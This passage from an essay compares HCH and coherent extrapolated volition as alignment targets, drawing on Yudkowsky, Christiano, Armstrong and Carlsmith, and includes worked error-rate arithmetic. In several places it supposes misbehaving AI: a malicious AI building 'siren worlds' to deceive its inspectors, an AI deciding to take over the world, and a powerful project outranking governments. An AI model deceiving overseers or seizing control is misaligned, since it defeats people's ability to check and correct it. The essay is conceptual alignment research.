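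Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that extrapolation would make human values simpler and therefore easier to give to a machine. For example, someone who could choose their own preferences might not keep an evolved craving for ice cream. This hope is less convincing, because although reflection may remove some accidental desires, people who learn more about music or friendship often come to care about more distinctions.

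Yudkowsky's main reason for changing people is moral growth. He did not want an AI to hold humanity forever to its builders' values, as an AI built by the ancient Greeks would have done. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had decided for every state that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky expects that something in any good future would similarly horrify people today. He suggests that some practice that now seems harmless, such as sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages, may turn out to be comparable to slavery.

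The example is a good reason not to treat present opinion as final. It helps less in deciding which changes to trust, since people in 2000 would tend to approve of the values they grew up with whether or not those values were better. The actual changes came through a civil war and long political struggle as well as argument, but an extrapolation from 1800 could count only what Americans of the time would have come to want by learning more, thinking longer and becoming more like the people they wished to be. Learning more would have corrected many false beliefs about enslaved people, but it might not have changed a slaveholder who had no such beliefs and simply wanted the profits, unless he also wished to be a better man.

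Yudkowsky's argument for including everyone relies on the advice that enemies would give each other. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and fear that they may be wrong. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to implement the Quran would be useless, but they could tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had grown up further with humanity. They would also want him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it himself.

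This is a good argument for people who don't yet know what the extrapolation will produce, but it is weaker once they find out, since each side accepts the procedure partly because it expects to be proved right. Arbital acknowledges that it is easier to agree on such a procedure before the AI has produced an answer, or if the AI doesn't reveal it.

### Does "wiser" presuppose wisdom?

An AI needs some account of wisdom to make people wiser, but the people best able to give one would seem to be the wiser people it doesn't yet know how to model. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in reply to a reader, Samantha Atkins, who suggested that the best goal might be the vision of a rare individual, which most people would share only once they were wise enough. He answered that the AI can only get the meaning of "wise enough" from people's own judgments of wisdom. He agreed that the definition can't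 be circular, since nobody can find out what the made-up word "flongy" should mean by asking how they would define it if they were flongier.

His solution is to begin with changes whose description does not mention wisdom. Let P be the present person. Then

W₁ = what P would call wisdom after learning more and thinking faster

P₁ = P made wiser in the sense of W₁

W₂ = what P₁ would call wisdom

and so on, until the definition stops changing. Each line uses only the lines above it, much as HCH with a budget defines each level by the level below. In Yudkowsky's image, the extrapolation climbs a mountain from the foothills of the present self, and no skyhook lifts it from above. The AI keeps track of the distance as it grows.

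This removes the circularity but does not guarantee a single endpoint. Unlike HCH with a budget, these steps might never end, or different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. Yudkowsky accepted that there could be several final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up in a Nice Place to Live. But if the final procedures give different answers about what is nice, none of them can settle whether that condition has been met.

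The first step also has to avoid hidden judgments about wisdom. This is difficult because people who think for longer will meet more arguments, and some bad arguments are persuasive. An extreme example from the Alignment Forum is a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain of anyone who sees it. The example concerns a related theory, that what is right is what a person would want on extrapolation. Under that theory, a change of mind counts only if it meets criteria that people would endorse for telling valid arguments from those that merely change minds. An AI that used people's present criteria would inherit their mistakes about what makes an argument valid, but to use improved criteria it would first need a way to improve them.

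People's idea of a valid argument therefore has to improve in steps, just as their idea of wisdom does. This can work if they start with a rough ability to tell persuasion from trickery, which most adults have. It would fail for someone whose present standard of validity rejected every argument that might correct it.

The steps must also start from people as they are. If someone takes a pill that makes them want to kill, the theory does not make killing right for them, because "right" still refers to the extrapolation of the mind they had before the pill. For the same reason, an AI that aims at the extrapolation of people's present minds gains nothing by drugging them so that their wishes are easier to satisfy.

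Infants may lack even the beginnings of the wishes that Yudkowsky's reply requires. A six-month-old does not want to become an adult, even though the child's genes and parents' expectations lead that way. Yudkowsky feared that an AI extrapolating only the infant's own mind might produce a greatly enhanced infant that never became an ordinary human. In CEV, the rest of humanity could want the child to grow up first. This is a good reason to extrapolate people together, but it also means that other people's idea of growing up decides what happens to the child.

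### The later version on Arbital

Arbital has a simpler list of changes, which replaces the general directions of 2004 with something closer to upper limits.

| What changes | Yudkowsky's 2004 essay | Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People know more | They know everything the AI knows |
| Thinking | They think faster and better | They think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments |
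| Character | They are more the people they wished they were | They know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or ability to modify themselves |
| Shared history | They have grown up further together | No separate condition |

Arbital gives two examples of how this might change someone's mind. A person who wants revenge on the Capulet family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

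The most important difference between the versions is how they treat character. In the 2004 version, the AI was to predict who people would become as their wish to be better took effect over the years. In the later version, the AI gives them knowledge of themselves and the means to change, and they decide what to do with both. This brings CEV closer to HCH, where all improvement comes from the person, although no copy in HCH ever sees the printout. It also leaves more undecided. Arbital notes that better self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The man who reads the printout could use his new self-control to suppress his bitterness or his guilt about it.

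Leaving out the shared history removes the clause that Muehlhauser and Helm considered vulnerable. It also removes the social forces that Yudkowsky had hoped would make people nicer. Considering all the arguments partly makes up for the loss of those forces, since a person would hear whatever others could have told them. But it doesn't replace living with others, which also makes people kinder.

The upper limits create a problem with distance, because someone who knows everything a superintelligence knows is already very far from anyone alive. Arbital's version does not use spread, muddle or distance. It requires only that most people would predictably want the same thing, which covers much of what spread was for but does not protect people from wishes they could not understand.

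A commenter on the page cites one of the philosopher David Sobel's criticisms of ideal advisor theories, that a perfected self might consider its original's life so inferior and hopeless that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests improving people only with knowledge and skills they could have acquired with enough time and resources, so that the improved self would regard the original as misinformed rather than hopeless. The 2004 rules also guard against this problem by giving little weight to a distant self's command to do something specific.

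Arbital also defends extrapolating only living humans. If animals deserve a vote, extrapolated people can decide to give them one, whereas designers who included animals from the start might make a mistake permanent. But by the same reasoning, the designers could extrapolate only themselves and let their extrapolated selves decide whether to include everyone else. Arbital answers that all living people form a simple group that people who disagree with each other can still accept, while a project that extrapolated only its contributors would look like an attempt to take over the world.

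### CEV in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still endorse a form of CEV, but they do not want anyone to work toward it now. *Aligned to whom?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls CEV "our own stab" at the question in its title. This version keeps the conditions that people know more and are more who they wish to be. It also says more about what to do when people disagree at the deepest level. The AI should then look for shared meta-principles to fall back on, presumably about how to treat one another despite the disagreement. It has to solve only enough human problems to make a catastrophic result unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares choose all living humans as the extrapolation base because many people who disagree could accept that choice, but they do not claim that it is ideal.

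They consider the subject mostly a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal. They also think it is dangerous to treat superintelligence as a prize whose winner decides what to do with it, because that encourages a race. They advise world leaders to first agree to halt development, which does not require any agreement about values.

Critics have also raised the question of consent. In the 2008 debate, Hanson told Yudkowsky that wanting an AI to love the choices of some fair procedure is still a preference of one's own, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that dividing a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to taking all of it. In 2026 Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made a related complaint to the podcast host Liron Shapira. Shapira summarizes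 the dispute in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, saying that Elmore thinks Yudkowsky did not properly take humanity's consent into account, while Yudkowsky thinks CEV already includes it.

CEV includes a form of consent, since extrapolated people can reject it. Yudkowsky also expected direct voting to replace it once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the AI relies on the consent it predicts improved people would give instead of asking the people who exist. Elmore also asked when Yudkowsky's team would have involved anyone else in building the machine, and the definition does not say.

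## Views that combine the two targets or reject both

Someone who sees merit in both HCH and CEV may not have to choose between them, because a project could pursue them at different times or use one to work out the other. Christiano also proposed a target that lies between the two, almost four years before he defined HCH. Other writers deny that any idealized deliberation can define what people should want.

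### A limited AI first and CEV later

Arbital recommends CEV for a project's second powerful AI. The first should be a Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its operators. Its main job would be a pivotal act, something relatively simple that gets humanity out of immediate danger. CEV's role is to settle in advance what everyone will try to do after that.

One reason for the delay is that CEV is hard to specify. Another is that an AI following CEV would have an open-ended mission and act on its own, whereas a task AI can finish a job and stop. According to Arbital, engineers would probably need to build a system that learns goals, use it to build an agent that understands what its operators mean, and then instruct that agent to follow CEV. Even this arrangement might last only until the agent first rewrote itself. Arbital describes CEV as worth considering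 for a first AI only if the idea turned out to be formally simpler than it looks and engineers had unusually long to prepare.

People can still agree on CEV before anyone is able to build it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol expect Dennis and Evelyn to develop the later AI. While the result is still unknown, all five can agree to extrapolate everyone's volition and set up checks to hold Dennis and Evelyn to the plan.

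Those checks would have to survive the pivotal act. A project that had just carried one out might be more powerful than any government, and its members could find the old agreement less attractive than when nobody was in control. Someone also has to choose the pivotal act, and CEV can't help with that because it comes later. HCH might be able to, because a limited AI needs good answers to limited questions, which don't require the base person to judge the whole future.

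### Yudkowsky's note of 2023

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a signed note to Arbital's CEV page, which suggests that even a second AI may be too early for CEV. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that one way of bargaining between extrapolated people would give far too much power to a small, spiteful minority. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that anyone who could not reliably see this, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He added that CEV probably wasn't a good move for "baseline humans" anyway, even if they had a long time to deliberate at their ordinary level of intelligence.

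The note does not mention HCH, but a long time to deliberate at ordinary human intelligence is very close to what HCH provides. If Yudkowsky is right, a project can't avoid the difficulty by asking HCH to design CEV, because the copies might all miss the same objection and agree that the design is sound. A related warning on Arbital concerns projects that keep redefining CEV until a version passes their tests. That version will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

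However, Cederborg is presumably a baseline human too, and he found the problem that Yudkowsky had missed. The episode is therefore weak evidence against human deliberation in general, but stronger evidence against relying on one person. A defender of HCH could answer that the base person, H, would have millions of person-days to look for objections, far more time than Yudkowsky had. Nobody knows how much of Yudkowsky's oversight was due to limited time and how much to Yudkowsky himself.

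The note also creates a problem for CEV's supporters. If people need better minds before they can safely attempt CEV, someone has to decide which changes would make their minds better. That is a smaller version of the choice CEV's designers already face, and ordinary people would have to make it.

### Asking one target for the other

HCH answers questions, so someone could ask it what CEV would output. Extrapolated humanity could also decide to replace CEV with something like HCH. If each target can lead to the other, it might not matter which one comes first.

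To test this, write D(P) for the procedure that a procedure P would choose to put in its own place. The two possible starts then give two sequences:

HCH, D(HCH), D(D(HCH)), …

CEV, D(CEV), D(D(CEV)), …

The choice between HCH and coherent extrapolated volition doesn't matter if both sequences end at the same procedure. But either sequence may stop immediately, because a procedure's output can be that same procedure. H might think that careful work by copies of H is already the best available method, and extrapolated people might think the same of extrapolation.

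If HCH does hand over to CEV, it hands over to H's version, in which H has decided what "know more" means and whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital's version includes very young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the resulting future. H might instead decide that infants have no volitions worth extrapolating. The people H did include could later add the infants, but until then they would be making decisions for the infants without giving the infants' volitions any weight.

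Asking HCH only to predict CEV's answer doesn't solve this. CEV's answer depends on the minds of billions of people H has never met. HCH can use only what H knows or can look up, so its prediction would be H's guess after a great deal of thought.

The opposite order, with CEV first, has one clear advantage because extrapolated humanity could choose HCH's base person, room and budget, which the designers would otherwise pick. But engineers would first need a working version of CEV, and their mistakes in building it could affect those choices.

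Nesting therefore moves the decision to the choice of starting procedure. It can still make that choice matter less, because the starting procedure doesn't have to be the best one if it can identify a better one, just as someone who can't perform surgery can often tell a good surgeon from a bad one. HCH and CEV would both benefit from this, provided that H, or extrapolated humanity, could recognize good judgment unlike their own.

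### Christiano's 2012 formalization

Christiano's earlier proposal, which he announced on LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, starts from one person, as HCH does, but lets that person change. He argued that while catastrophe threatens, people should focus on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time.

Christiano's definition has two main parts, H and T. H here is a mathematical description of a particular human brain. The definition would include neuroimaging data from a real person and pick out H by an exhaustive search for a model that explains the data. T is an idealized computer for the modeled person to use. Christiano said that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine, or of a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory, would be exact enough. The modeled person works with T for as long as they need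 and then outputs U, which the AI tries to maximize.

According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, U is whatever utility function the modeled person comes up with after centuries of reflection. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano said that the person would probably just output a number. That number can still depend on what the AI does, because the person can use T to simulate the AI and reward it for good behavior. For example, they could encourage it to replace itself with a completely different sort of agent. One commenter compared this to a trade between the AI, which can act in the real world but cares only about a number in a hypothetical one, and the people in the hypothetical world, who care about the real world but can't act in it.

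As with CEV, the AI would only have to reason about the likely result, much as we can be fairly sure that U would be low if the AI tortured people. A commenter used an altered definition to show that this might fail. It replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly turn back into it, and begins with an exhaustive search that recovers the data. The altered definition specifies the same U, and people would still expect torture to score badly, but an AI that had only the hash could not work that out from the definition.

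Christiano hoped the AI could learn about U by watching people or asking them. A commenter doubted that an AI with limited computing power could form a usable model of a human even from the original data. Another worry was that the AI would do great damage before it understood what U favored, such as by turning everything into computers to calculate U. One reply was that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over the world would probably also see why it should not destroy it.

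Other readers asked what would happen to the person inside. One imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box for life with a single moral question, and eventually giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making their surroundings extremely pleasant. They could also create a community to work with by emulating themselves or other people, or by simulating worlds like Earth.

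This makes the box less cruel but gives the person many more ways to go wrong. They might create an attractive companion and put off the moral question forever. They would also have to organize a society of emulated people while preventing their own values from drifting, which another commenter thought far too hard for one person. Christiano himself raised the further problem that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation. He thought that in their place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might have the AI serve them instead of the people outside.

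HCH avoids some of this because a copy in its plain version has no time to change much, whereas the person in the 2012 design can live for centuries and build minds that the original person would not recognize. The long life makes it easier to learn a difficult subject, which cousin_it doubted HCH could do, but the judge at the end may have little in common with the person the designers picked.

CEV starts with everyone and specifies how to improve them. In Christiano's 2012 design, the designers choose one brain and leave any improvements to that person, who might or might not recreate the rest of humanity and consult it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers CEV because it seems more democratic and tries to allow for moral improvement. The first reason is stronger, since someone with centuries to reflect can also improve morally, although the 2012 design doesn't require it.

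The same post objects that some choices in building the brain model look technical but are moral. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the ability to go hungry may also be part of why people sympathize with each other. Perhaps the modeled person should feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. HCH's designers would similarly have to decide whether H is hungry.

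Opinions differed on whether leaving so much to the modeled person was a strength. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked the design for being "more agnostic about meta-ethics", meaning it takes no firm position on what moral claims are. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the design leaves the main work to human uploads (emulated people) without saying how they should do it. It proposes discovering how humans make decisions, idealizing that procedure by the procedure's own criteria, and giving the result to an AI. This would explain more, but there would be no target to discuss until a problem in neuroscience and another in decision theory were solved.

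Christiano claimed only that his goal was precise and not obviously terrible. He told LessWrong's readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that they could now state their objections fairly concretely. The objections about the hash and the hungry brain are good examples, because each identifies a part of the definition that would have to change.

### Armstrong's objection

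The 2012 design also gave the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong the idea for siren worlds. A siren world is a possible world that is terrible but passes every test people have thought of for a good one. In the simplest story, a malicious AI designs such a world to deceive its inspectors. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that even without a malicious AI, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds would eventually find siren worlds, and they would fool the people inspecting them. Armstrong compares this search to the one in Christiano's design.

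Armstrong later used siren worlds in a more general objection to indirect normativity. He listed several ways idealized deliberation could go wrong. The people in it might fall for a siren world, put bad social pressure on one another, or become twisted by their environment in ways nobody can yet predict. We can describe these failures from outside the process and say that some precaution would make them less likely without ruling them out, so we must already have some idea of human values that is separate from whatever the process produces. Armstrong argued that the process therefore can't be the definition of those values. With a better understanding of what values are, designers might be able to automate the check for failure and include it in the definition.

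One reply was that the idealized people could do the same thing by developing a theory of how their deliberation might fail, quarantining parts of the deliberation, and studying those parts from outside. They would then avoid any failure that someone could anticipate and that they could fix by noticing it.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems, and he did not trust idealized versions of other people to think of them too. They might also think of them too late, after altering themselves. Since he didn't consider himself special, he expected other people to notice problems he had missed. The process would therefore need many different people, which would make it more likely to fail for social reasons unless someone designed it carefully in advance.

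This is a strong argument against starting HCH from a single person, and for discussing the flaws of any such process before building it. It less clearly calls for a complete theory of values. Another participant suggested giving the deliberators a core set of considerations from which they could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed and added that a theory of human values was a direct way to settle some of the critical considerations.

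Someone else asked why people now should be better able to solve these problems than people later. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us much better than those on simulated future people, and that we agree with our present values more than with whatever theirs might be. He would settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the simulated people. His answer works best if the main danger is that values will drift. If the main danger is that our present values are mistaken, as Yudkowsky's example of the ancient Greeks illustrates, the fact that we agree with them is not a good reason to settle questions about values now.

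Much of this objection does not apply to HCH or CEV as guides for a machine. People use thermometers even though a thermometer doesn't define temperature. But they can check one thermometer against another, and it is much harder to say what an idealization target should be checked against.

### Carlsmith's objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a correct reading to check against. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. This had been something like his own best guess about ethics. On this view, the idealized version's judgment is final, and the actual person can only try to work out what that judgment would be.

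Carlsmith tests this on Galaxy Joe, an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal to the ordinary Joe, though he says it is a little like happiness. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe says that would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Joe has to decide whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien, and Carlsmith sees no obvious fact that would settle this.

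The natural response is to specify an idealization that could not turn Joe into an alien. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one.

Facts don't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. Designers would face this problem even if they picked a procedure that looks right whatever a person wants, such as giving them all the facts. The order in which people learn the facts may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel can't find out from the facts alone whether reading it would be an education or a kind of brainwashing.

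Another option is to use the idealization procedure that the person actually favors. Carlsmith's example is CEV's clause about the people we wish we were. But people can be as torn about who they wish to be as about anything else, and this approach treats their present wishes about idealization as infallible. Someone might want to lock in certain beliefs early, for example, and so never learn that they were false.

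The remaining option is to ask which procedure the person would favor after idealization. This is circular in the way Yudkowsky tried to avoid when defining wisdom. Many procedures would also leave the person approving of the procedure used, including one that brainwashed them into wanting as many paperclips as possible and being grateful for it.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem of arbitrary limits with an example very close to HCH. In it, what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies taking a thousand years to check each step. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking. The same question applies to HCH's budget. An engineer can answer that any large budget is better than none, but someone who claims that the output is correct by definition can't give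 that answer.

Carlsmith still sees some use in idealization. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. He also accepts that many procedures might lead to similar results, but he thinks a person could refuse to follow them even if they all agreed. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would not have to obey that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact he has to decide how to respond to.

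In Carlsmith's picture, idealized selves are advisers with as much authority as a person chooses to give them. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited time, but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, but less as it builds a civilization of copies and new minds whose concerns he can no longer follow. Yudkowsky's measure of distance reflects a similar reaction, although in CEV the AI decides how much to discount an idealized self, while Carlsmith leaves that to each person.

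HCH is an adviser when a person can read its answer and reject it. An AI that simply acts on the output of HCH or CEV treats that output as an authority, and somebody must have given the output that authority on everyone else's behalf. Carlsmith writes about one person deciding what to value, and his argument doesn't cover how billions of people could decide this together.

One reader of the essay would trust an alter ego who saw more and thought better, but only within the limits of what human minds evolved to handle. Beyond them, the reader expected human judgment to break down. That view would favor HCH, whose copies are always ordinary people, over an extrapolation that gives people the speed and knowledge of a superintelligence.

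Christiano also replied to the essay, agreeing that idealization doesn't work as a definition of goodness. But he considered it a useful guide for people who are too busy avoiding catastrophe or competing with each other to think well. They could move in small steps, at each step approving the next, and begin by removing the risk of extinction or some destructive kinds of conflict. He expected this simple method to lose its value quickly once the most obvious and urgent problems were fixed. People would then face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. He thought even the early steps would involve value judgments, because they could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

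## Which human flaws each target keeps and which it removes

A person's desires can conflict, and a target that improves people has to favor some over others. Yudkowsky tests CEV on such a conflict, again using Fred, the hunter-gatherer who wanted the diamond. Fred has decided to murder a man named Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people and someone needs to stop him.

### Fred and Steve

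Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. An AI running CEV can see in its model of Fred's mind that his motive is hatred and that he made up a public-spirited reason afterwards. But Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy one day and hate nobody. The AI predicts that he will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but that his wish to stop hating will keep growing. It then works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would give up the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

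Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He would refuse to kill Steve even if it were, so he uses the example only to consider whether killing Steve would help Fred.

CEV's other improvements might not have removed Fred's wish to kill Steve. If Steve had never hurt anyone, knowing more would show Fred that his stated reason was false, but he could find another because he hates Steve. His stated reason would still hold if Steve really does hurt people. With more time to think, Fred might notice that he has no wish to kill other men who have done as much harm. Only the clause about the people we wish we were addresses the hatred itself, and the AI can apply it here because Fred wishes to be free of his hatred.

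Suppose Fred is the base person in HCH and the question is whether Steve should die. With the budget that cousin_it proposed, the copy at the top has a day and ten questions. He will probably ask what Steve has done, whether Steve will do it again and whether anything short of death would stop him. Each question goes to another copy of Fred, who also hates Steve. One copy remembers every injury Steve caused and none of his kindnesses, and another dismisses exile as too risky. None of the copies lies, but the top copy ends up with ten reports that agree and a much better case for murder than the real Fred could have made alone.

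HCH could still get this right, because every copy also believes that hatred is no reason to kill. The top copy could ask, "Do I want this because I hate him?" No copy can read Fred's mind, but it can look for signs of hatred. The top copy could also hide Steve's identity by asking a second copy, "What should happen to a man who did #1?", where #1 is a pointer to a list of Steve's acts without his name. If the second copy recommends exile, the top copy would learn something about his own motives.

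But someone has to think of asking, and a man who believes his own excuse sees no need to. The top copy must also accept the reply, and he may decide that the copy who didn't see the name missed what is special about Steve. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone asks, the same chance that the copy who checks finds the hatred, and the same chance that the top copy then drops the plan. HCH would correct the mistake about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A bigger budget mainly makes it more likely that someone asks, because copies with spare questions can use some to check their motives. It helps less with the last step, which depends on how one man reacts to what he reads.

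Fred is an unfair choice of base person, since paulfchristiano hoped for good results only from someone prudent and wise. A designer would look for a person who routinely checks their own motives. But most people have someone like Steve, a political party or a foreign country that they can't think about fairly. Every copy in HCH shares that blind spot, while in CEV Fred is only one of billions of people.

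### Nine flaws

HCH's effect on several other flaws depends on its budget, and CEV's often depends on how the designers read a clause.

| Flaw | HCH | CEV | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Keeps, unless H can work them out or look them up | Removes | HCH: the budget |
| Too little time | Reduces | Removes | HCH: the budget |
| Random slips | Reduces | Removes | HCH: the budget |
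| Systematic bias | Keeps, unless H knows of it | Reduces | CEV: whether "thought faster" includes reasoning correctly |
| Self-deception | Keeps, unless a copy checks and others listen | Removes | HCH: the budget. CEV: whether "knew more" includes facts about oneself |
| Malice | Keeps | Removes if the person wishes to lose it | CEV: which wishes count as wishes to be better |
| Weakness of will | Mostly avoids | Removes if the person wishes to lose it | HCH: the length of a copy's day. CEV: which part of the person counts |
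| Openness to manipulation | Keeps, and may worsen | Reduces | HCH: the budget. CEV: which influences "grown up farther together" includes |
| Moral narrowness | Keeps, unless an argument moves H | Reduces | CEV: who influences whom in growing up together |

CEV's advantage is clearest when people are missing facts. In a comment under a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, Yudkowsky discusses someone about to drink a glass of bleach they think is water. An accurate model of this person predicts that they will drink it. If the AI can separate the person's values from their beliefs, it can replace those beliefs with its own, run the model again and find that they want water.

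Fred's values and beliefs are harder to separate, because his hatred has shaped what he believes about Steve. The AI can correct those beliefs, but the hatred that distorted them will remain. Yudkowsky expects any accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. He doubts that adding facts to it or running it forward in time would be enough to get consistent advice from it.

Removing ignorance may also damage a person's judgment. The post co-written by crazy88 applies to CEV several objections made by David Sobel. Sobel claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. An ideal adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at the end. Sobel argues that this could drive the adviser insane. HCH's copies avoid the problem because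 they don't live other lives, but if Sobel is right, they also can't judge those lives properly.

HCH exists largely to give people more time, and how well it does this depends only on its budget. Slips are mistakes that H makes on some attempts and not on others, and copies of H can catch them by repeating each other's work. In CEV, the AI considers many ways a person's thinking could go and looks for what is predictable across them, so a mistake that occurs in only a few of them has little effect.

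A systematic bias is a mistake that H makes every time. If H knows that he underestimates how long projects take, he can ask a copy to look up how long similar projects took, but a bias he has never heard of will stay. If "thought faster" in CEV only means giving existing mental processes more computing power, a biased person reaches the same conclusions sooner. If it also lets the AI repair those processes, someone has to define correct reasoning.

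Weakness of will does little harm in HCH. A smoker who can't quit can still say truthfully that quitting would be better, because answering the question doesn't involve resisting a cigarette. The weakness matters more when the copies carry out their work. A copy who gets bored in the afternoon may skip a tedious check, and other copies with similar tasks will probably get bored too, though a shorter day would help. CEV can strengthen the will of a smoker who wishes for more self-control, if the AI treats this wish, and not the craving, as the smoker's own.

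A larger budget can make HCH more vulnerable to manipulation, because a wider search is more likely to find a persuasive falsehood, or perhaps even cousin_it's self-repeating "universal answer". In CEV, people who think better should see through more tricks, and the extrapolation need not "search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show". However, someone still has to decide whether a crude but sound argument counts as trash talk.

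Moral narrowness means caring only about some people, such as those in one's own village. H could ask copies of himself to argue on behalf of outsiders, but they would all come from the same village. In CEV, people would grow up with the outsiders, which may change them in ways that argument can't. But if most people were selfish, growing up together could also make the others more selfish.

### What more copies can correct

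Copies can correct one another only where they make different mistakes. Suppose that H gets 20% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong, and decides to ask five copies and go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose that the copies share half their errors. On 10% of questions, something about H makes every copy wrong. On the other 90%, each copy is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others. Each copy still gets 20% wrong overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. A majority vote of five copies is wrong on about 1.15% of that 90%, so its total error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115, or about 11%.

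| Copies voting | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

A billion copies would still be wrong on 10% of the questions. H would also have trouble telling which ones, because the copies agree whenever they share an error. If all errors are independent, a unanimous vote of five copies is wrong about one time in a thousand. If the copies share half of their errors, a unanimous vote is wrong about one time in six, but the majority in a split vote is wrong less than 3% of the time, so H would be safer trusting that majority than a unanimous vote.

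HCH mostly splits questions into parts, so an error in one part can make the whole answer wrong. Suppose an answer is right only if ten smaller answers are all right, and each copy of H answers a smaller question correctly 80% of the time. If H takes the majority answer of five copies on each question, and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 55% of the time. Using fifteen copies for each raises this to 96%. But if each smaller question has a 10% chance of misleading every copy, the figure can't rise above 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, however many copies H uses.

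Exact copies of H, given the same question in identical rooms with no element of chance, would all make the same slips. To make their slips more independent, H has to vary the task, for example by asking one copy to prove a claim and another to look for a counterexample.

### Averaging one person and averaging many

Psychologists have measured how far people can correct their own errors by trying again. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different answer to each. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues ran a preregistered replication and report its results alongside the original figures in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). Error here is the squared distance from the truth, averaged over the questions.

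| Study | Second guess | People | Error of first guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 255 | 555 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 471 | 589 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 467 |

In both studies, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The benefit of waiting between guesses is uncertain. In the original experiment, waiting three weeks roughly doubled the improvement over the first guess, from 8% to 18%. In the replication, waiting did not significantly change that improvement, although it did increase the improvement over the second guess.

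*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compares this with asking someone else, using a much larger set of guesses from almost 1.2 million entries in a competition at Dutch casinos. Late in 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many objects were in a transparent container, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

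The analysis divides each error into a bias μ that everyone shares, a personal bias that varies between people with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². The expected squared errors are then

t guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

one guess each by T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

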